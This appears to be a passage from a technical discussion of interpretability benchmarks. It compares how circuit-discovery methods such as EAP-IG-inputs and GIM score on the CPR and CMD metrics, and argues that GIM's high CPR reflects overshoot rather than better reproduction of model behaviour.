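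The CPR and CMD of one method usually describe different circuits. On a single curve, CMD can't be smaller than the gap between CPR and 1, so EAP-IG-inputs, with a CPR of 1.85, would need a CMD of at least 0.85. Its CMD is 0.03. The circuits differ because Mueller and colleagues rank connections by signed score for CPR, which leaves harmful ones until last, and by absolute score for CMD. Uniform gradient sampling never gives negative scores, so its CPR of 0.97 and CMD of 0.03 describe the same circuits and fit a single curve. A method with a high CPR and a low CMD has therefore not found one circuit that is good in both ways.

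### Newer methods and overshoot

Several later papers use one or both scores. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a combination of several methods had the best CPR and CMD on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD for its comparison on Llama 3.1, where its method came first on three tasks and second on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports both scores for a method that performs about as well as gradient-based ones on four model families.

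*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIM, the method with the largest gains in CPR. If an attention layer attends equally to two positions that carry the same information, blocking one shifts attention to the other and the output doesn't change, so both look unimportant. GIM estimates the effect of blocking them together. Its average CPR is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, and its CMD is about the same.

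Edin, Christensen and colleagues conclude that GIM is more faithful than other circuit methods, but the CPR results support a narrower claim. GIM's highest CPR is 3.54, for Gemma-2 on the sentence-completion task. The full model contributes only 0.25 to this score, so the smaller circuits must have an average f of about 4.4. Their outputs therefore favour the correct answer far more strongly than those of the model they are meant to explain. GIM's lead on CPR may come from separating helpful components from harmful ones more accurately. This helps identify what drives a correct answer, but by CMD, GIM reproduces the model's behaviour no better than EAP-IG-inputs does.
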